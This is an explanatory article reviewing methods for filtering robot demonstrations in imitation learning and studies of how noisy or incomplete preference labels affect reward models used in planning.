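Suppose several people teach a robot to put a spoon in a rack. All of them succeed, but some pick up the spoon by the edge of its bowl, and it tends to slip when the robot tries the same grip. Checking whether each demonstration succeeded won't reveal the problem. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, look for it in the robot's own attempts. Their method, Demo-SCORE, has five steps:

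1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations, saving copies at several points during training.
2. Run each copy on the task and record which runs succeed.
3. Train small networks, called classifiers, to estimate from the robot's position at one moment whether the run will succeed. Each classifier learns from one of the earlier copies. Keep the one that best predicts the results of the last copy.
4. Average this classifier's estimates over every moment of each demonstration, and discard demonstrations with a low average.
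5. Train a new policy on the rest.

In symbols, a demonstration with T moments stays if

(1/T) × [q(s₁) + q(s₂) + … + q(s_T)] > γ

where q(s) is the estimated probability of success from position s, and γ is the classifier's average estimate over the robot runs it learned from.

In two simulated tasks, Demo-SCORE raised average success by 15 to 35 percentage points. In the task of fitting a square nut onto a peg, success rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, averaged over several mixtures of demonstrations. Adding the robot's successful runs to the training data, without removing any demonstrations, gave 88.2%. Testing the classifier on a different copy of the policy was important, because success was only 88.5% without it.

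Demo-SCORE also worked on a real two-armed robot. Success rates rose by 15 to 40 percentage points in four tasks, though the smaller gains are uncertain with 30 runs per policy. For picking up a strawberry from a crowded plate, the method tended to discard demonstrations that approached the strawberry from above. For picking up a marker pen, it discarded those that gripped the edge of the cap. In a longer task that used some of the RoboCrowd demonstrations, the robot had to fill a cup with jelly beans and deliver it, and its success rate rose from 0% to 20%.

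Chen and colleagues say that people may find such flaws hard to recognise. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from the robots' performance, not from annotators' judgements of the demonstrations. A direct test would show people the spoon videos and ask which grips the robot could copy. They might do quite well with the spoon and much worse with the other simulated task, inserting a peg into a socket. In some of the peg demonstrations, the arms were in positions that could block the robot's overhead camera, and an annotator watching from another angle would not notice this.

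Most of the varied strategies in the simulations came from scripts. For example, one script gripped the nut at the middle of a side and another at a corner. Such clear differences are probably easier for a classifier to detect than the gradual differences between people.

Demo-SCORE can also discard a good strategy because it is rare. A robot may fail with a grip because the grip is unreliable, or because the robot was trained on only a few examples of it. The classifier treats the grip as bad in both cases, although more demonstrations would fix the second problem. The classifier also needs some successes to learn from. In the jelly bean task, the first policy never finished, so Chen and colleagues gave partial credit for completed steps. They recommend the method only for the last stage of training, because removing demonstrations reduces the range of situations the robot has experienced.

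### Human grades and automatic scores

Some automatic scores don't require the robot to attempt the task. Researchers often compare these scores with human grades before they train anything.

The score that Hejna and colleagues use measures how much a situation tells us about the demonstrator's next action. This is the mutual information between situations S and actions A,

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

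where H, the entropy, measures unpredictability in bits. Suppose a driver meets four junctions equally often and has four possible actions. If she always takes the same action at a given junction, and a different one at each, H(A) is 2 bits, H(A | S) is zero and the score is 2. If she tosses a coin between two actions at each junction but still uses all four equally often overall, H(A | S) is 1 and the score falls to 1. If she goes straight on everywhere, both entropies are zero and so is the score.

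A high score means that the actions vary between situations but are predictable within each one, which makes them easier to copy. Each demonstration's score is its average contribution to the total. One weakness is that a long pause can raise the score, because a robot arm that isn't moving is very predictable.

Hejna and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations first and tracked the average human grade of the rest. On the RoboMimic tasks with camera images, filtering by their score left better-graded demonstrations than any other method they tried. On a dish-rack task, it did as well as filtering by human labels. But the operator had made half of the dish-rack demonstrations bad on purpose, for example by dropping objects or moving jerkily, and such flaws are easier to detect than those of people doing their best.

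Curation also improved the policies. On the RoboMimic can task, policies trained on the selected images and actions had a success rate more than 10 percentage points higher than those trained on everything. On the nut task, the paper's score was the only one tested for which training on the selected data beat training on all of it.

Agreement with human grades still doesn't guarantee a better policy. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (Sojib, Arthanat and Begum, 2026) compared several scores on RoboMimic and on Layman2, a dataset of demonstrations by 15 non-experts, graded from 1 to 3. Half the demonstrations were removed each time. The table shows the Layman2 results for policies that received exact object positions instead of images. CUPID estimates how much each demonstration contributed to a policy's performance, and the spectral score is the paper's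 own.

| Basis for removal | Average grade of the rest, can | Policy success, can | Average grade of the rest, nut | Policy success, nut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | About 2 | 31% | About 2 | 44% |
| Human grades | 2.67 | 71% | 2.67 | 73% |
| Mutual information | 2.57 | 78% | 2.48 | 66% |
| CUPID | 2.53 | 21% | 2.50 | 27% |
| Spectral score | 2.67 | 86% | 2.64 | 79% |

Human grades clearly helped, but they did not predict the gap between mutual information and CUPID. The two methods kept demonstrations with almost the same average grades, yet the resulting policies differed by 57 points on one task and 39 on the other.

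If the three grades are equally common, 2.67 is the highest average grade a method can reach by removing half the demonstrations. To reach it, the method must keep every demonstration with the top grade and half of those with the middle one. In the can results, human grades and the spectral score were both at or near this maximum, so they kept nearly the same mix of grades, yet their policies differed by 15 points. Some of that difference may be luck, since each result averages three training runs, but it may also matter which middle-graded demonstrations a method keeps. The grades are too coarse to distinguish between these demonstrations.

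The spectral score is supposed to detect jerky movements. It breaks the path of the robot's hand into slow and fast oscillations and adds up their power,

W = sum over all frequencies of |X(Ω)|²

where X(Ω) is the strength of the oscillation at frequency Ω. Demonstrations with a high W go first. But by a standard result called Parseval's theorem, this total equals the sum of the squared hand positions, apart from a scaling factor. Playing the moments of a recording in random order would make it extremely jerky without changing W. As defined, the score mostly rises with the length of the recording and with the hand's distance from the point where the coordinates start.

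The spectral score may work anyway because beginners take longer. In *RoboDrop* (2026), Xu, Xu and colleagues found that length alone distinguished skilled operators' RoboMimic demonstrations from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. The spectral score also takes only about 10 seconds per dataset, compared with five hours for mutual information.

Sojib and colleagues also asked five residents of a retirement facility to teach a robot to open a microwave. Using the spectral score to remove 40% of each person's demonstrations raised average success from 15% to 38%. Success rose for all five, though for one only from 10% to 15% in 20 runs.

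### Scores based on trusted demonstrations

Other scores use a small set of demonstrations that the developer trusts. They estimate whether training the policy on a new demonstration would make it better or worse at predicting the trusted ones.

During training, each recorded action pulls the network's settings in some direction. The gradient g gives the direction in which the error on that action rises fastest, so training takes a small step of size η the opposite way. If g_trusted is the gradient of the error on the trusted demonstrations, the step changes that error by about

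−η (g · g_trusted)

The error on the trusted demonstrations falls if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and rises if they point in opposite directions. Most of these methods divide each gradient by its length so that only its direction matters.

Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, score each recorded action by comparing it with every trusted action and keeping only the best match. Reaching for a banana may have little in common with lifting it, so averaging over all the trusted actions would add noise. They then average these scores over each demonstration, because choosing single actions gave them too many moments of grasping and too few of reaching.

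One test of this selection method used RoboMimic's paired recordings, half of which show the operator tossing the can away. After selection, 99.4% of the retained actions came from successful demonstrations, and a new policy trained on them succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best rival method. In a test with a real robot picking up a banana, the success rate was 86.7%, compared with 56.7% for the best rival.

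These two tests mostly required the method to separate successes from failures, which an annotator could often do by watching the end of the recording. The researchers also gave the method the true number of successes as the number of demonstrations to keep. The results are therefore weaker evidence about whether the method can grade successful demonstrations, which annotators find harder.

Xu and colleagues tested a related method, RoboDrop, on successful but clumsy demonstrations as well. It compares each recorded moment with trusted moments that have similar images and written instructions. On RoboMimic, it separated skilled operators' demonstrations from the others with an AUROC of 0.88, only slightly better than using demonstration length alone.

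It did better with real robots. For each of four tasks, skilled operators recorded 80 demonstrations and less skilled ones recorded 20. Each method removed a fifth of the demonstrations, and the researchers then ran the policies trained on the rest 80 times in all. Policies trained without curation succeeded 35% of the time.

| Method | Detection of less skilled operators (AUROC) | Policy success |
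|---|---|---|
| RoboDrop | 0.98 | 64% |
| Behavior Retrieval | 0.95 | 59% |
| DataMIL | 0.86 | 49% |
| Quality over Quantity | 0.83 | 46% |
| Scizor | 0.79 | 45% |

Unlike in the Layman2 results, methods that were better at detecting less skilled operators also produced better policies here. The top two methods differ by only four runs out of 80, which could easily be chance. When RoboDrop set the number of demonstrations to remove automatically, the success rate was 67.5%.

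People still set the standard in these methods by choosing the trusted demonstrations. A good demonstration may therefore score lower just for using the opposite arm, as with the RoboCrowd grades.

### Detecting a flaw without improving the policy

*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) gives the clearest warning against relying on detection. Bedi scripted demonstrations of a robot carrying an object to a target in a simple simulator. In 40% of them, Bedi made the gripper open too early, so the robot dropped the object on the way. Bedi then tested whether seven automatic scores could find the flawed demonstrations. For each score, Bedi also trained policies on 150 demonstrations from the better-scoring part of the data, which kept the amount of data equal.

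The kNN score measures how far a demonstration is from the ones most similar to it, and trajectory alignment compares its path with the whole dataset. The table shows these two scores and some of the others.

| Filter | Detection (AUROC) | Policy success |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect filter | 1 | 62.7% |
| kNN | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Length | 0.50 | 38.7% |
| Trajectory alignment | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| No curation | – | 36.0% |
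| Smoothness | 0.24 | 27.3% |

Bedi describes kNN and trajectory alignment as about equally good at detecting the flaw, but only kNN clearly improved the policy. The policy from trajectory alignment did no better than the one from length, which couldn't detect the flaw at all. The smoothness score rated the flawed demonstrations higher, and its policy had the lowest success rate.

To estimate roughly how much of the difference detection explains, suppose the scores of good and flawed demonstrations follow bell curves of equal width and a developer keeps the best-scoring 60%. An AUROC of 0.86 would then reduce the share of flawed demonstrations from 40% to about 18%, and an AUROC of 0.76 to about 25%. If success rises steadily as that share falls, the policies should succeed about 51% and 46% of the time, respectively. The kNN policy came close to its predicted rate, while the alignment policy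 was nine points below its prediction.

Trajectory alignment may have discarded good demonstrations that the policy needed. AUROC doesn't measure whether the good demonstrations a filter discards are unusual and useful. Chance could also explain part of the gap, since Bedi trained only three policies for each filter and ran each policy 50 times.

Bedi acknowledges that the audit covers one task in a toy simulator, with artificial flaws. It also provides little evidence about human judges. Anyone watching would notice the robot drop the object, so the case is nearly the opposite of the spoon problem. A stronger audit would use real operators' mistakes and include annotators among the methods.

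### Training on noisy preference labels

Researchers can test preference labels the same way, by adding or removing doubtful labels and retraining. Three older studies seem to disagree about how much wrong labels matter.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained systems to play nine Atari games, using expert demonstrations and then preferences between clips of about 1.7 seconds. In most experiments a program that knew the game score labelled the pairs of clips, and in the others contractors did. The contractors mislabelled about 5% to 10% of the pairs, and errors at that rate were harmful mainly in one game.

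*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf et al., 2024) found that, for simulated walking robots, training only on pairs with high annotator agreement did not meaningfully improve the policies. But *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao et al., 2024) found that raising preference noise by 10 percentage points could lower a language model's win rate by about 30 points.

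The amount of noise already in the data probably explains some of the difference, because the same increase in the error rate is harder to offset when labels are already poor. By the rule of thumb used earlier, labels with a random error rate of e are worth (1 − 2e)² as much as perfect ones. Going from no errors to 10% reduces their value from 1 to 0.64, which a developer can offset with about 50% more labels. Going from 30% to 40% reduces it from 0.16 to 0.04, so the developer would need four times as many labels.

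The Atari systems also differed from a language model trained on a fixed set of labels in their starting point and in when they received labels. They began by imitating an expert, so they did not depend on labels alone, and annotators labelled their latest attempts as training went on. If a mistaken reward led to bad play, annotators could then mark that play down, whereas the language model gets no new labels to correct such a mistake.

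The studies also measured success differently. A win rate is how often a judge prefers one system's answers to another's, so it can change a lot when quality changes slightly. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 1.4 points gives a win rate of 80%, and losing that lead reduces it to 50%. A game score may fall much less sharply.

Selecting pairs with high agreement failed to help the walking robots, and nothing above explains why. These pairs have fewer wrong labels, but there are fewer of them and most are easy to judge. Pairs on which annotators disagree are often close in quality, and a policy that is already fairly good may need to learn from those.

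### Accurate labels that fail in planning

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, provide more direct evidence that close pairs matter. Their simulated robot arm had to open a drawer. A policy copied from ten scripted demonstrations already did this every time. They then added a planner, which tries to improve on the policy by looking ahead. At each moment it generates 256 slightly different versions of the policy's next 20 actions, scores them with a reward model and combines them, giving each version a weight proportional to

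exp(score / λ)

The robot then carries out the first action of the combined plan. A large λ gives all 256 versions about equal weight, while a small λ makes the planner rely almost entirely on the top-scoring ones, which the researchers call hard search.

To train the reward model, one of the two researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without knowing their true returns. He answered "can't tell" for 55 pairs and agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the other 245. The resulting model predicted the preferred clip in new pairs 97% of the time, more often than any other model they trained, but with hard search the robot never opened the drawer.

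| What the planner used, with hard search | Drawer opened |
|---|---|
| The true reward | 10 of 10 runs |
| A model trained on 500 simulated labels, 86% to 88% accurate | 11 of 20 |
| A model trained on the 300 human labels | 0 of 20 |
| The same 300 pairs, all in their true order | 6 of 10 |
| The same pairs with 55 dropped at random | 6 of 10 |
| Only the 245 decided pairs, all in their true order | Never |

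The last three rows show that the problem was the missing order within the particular 55 pairs that the annotator could not tell apart, not the smaller number of pairs. Correcting the few human mistakes on the decided pairs did not help.

The planner needs close pairs because its 256 options are all small variations on one plan. A reward model can learn from obvious comparisons that opening the drawer is better than waving the arm about, but this doesn't help the planner choose between two ways of reaching for the handle. In the recorded failure, the arm started pulling about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

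Tests on new pairs don't reveal this weakness if those pairs are as easy as the old ones. A model trained on 500 simulated labels got 88% of new pairs right, but its scores for the planner's own options correlated only 0.07 with their true returns.

Hard search also makes each error more damaging. Bakshi and Bose prove that

true gain ≥ predicted gain − σ × √(N/k − 1)

when the planner spreads its weight equally over the best k of N options, where σ is how much the model's errors vary between options. With 256 options, the square root is 1.7 if the planner uses the best 64 and about 16 if it uses only the best one. The same errors can therefore do about nine times as much harm. With gentle search, the model trained on human labels opened the drawer in all 20 runs.

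When the arm had to slide a plate, however, the human labels did better. A model trained on them had an average return of 1,066 with hard search, compared with 499 for one trained on simulated labels for the same pairs. The human labels came only from the two researchers, and all the experiments were simulated, so the drawer result shows that accurate labels can fail but not how often they do.

Labels on the planner's own attempts worked better. When half of the 500 simulated labels came from those attempts, the average return on the drawer task with hard search rose from 504 to 834. People would find such labels hard to give. Bakshi and Bose each compared 100 pairs of the planner's options to help set how hard it searched, and answered "can't tell" about 70% of the time. When the planner used comparisons by the person whose labels had trained the reward model, it relied on the model too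 much and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other person's comparisons, it barely searched and opened the drawer every time.
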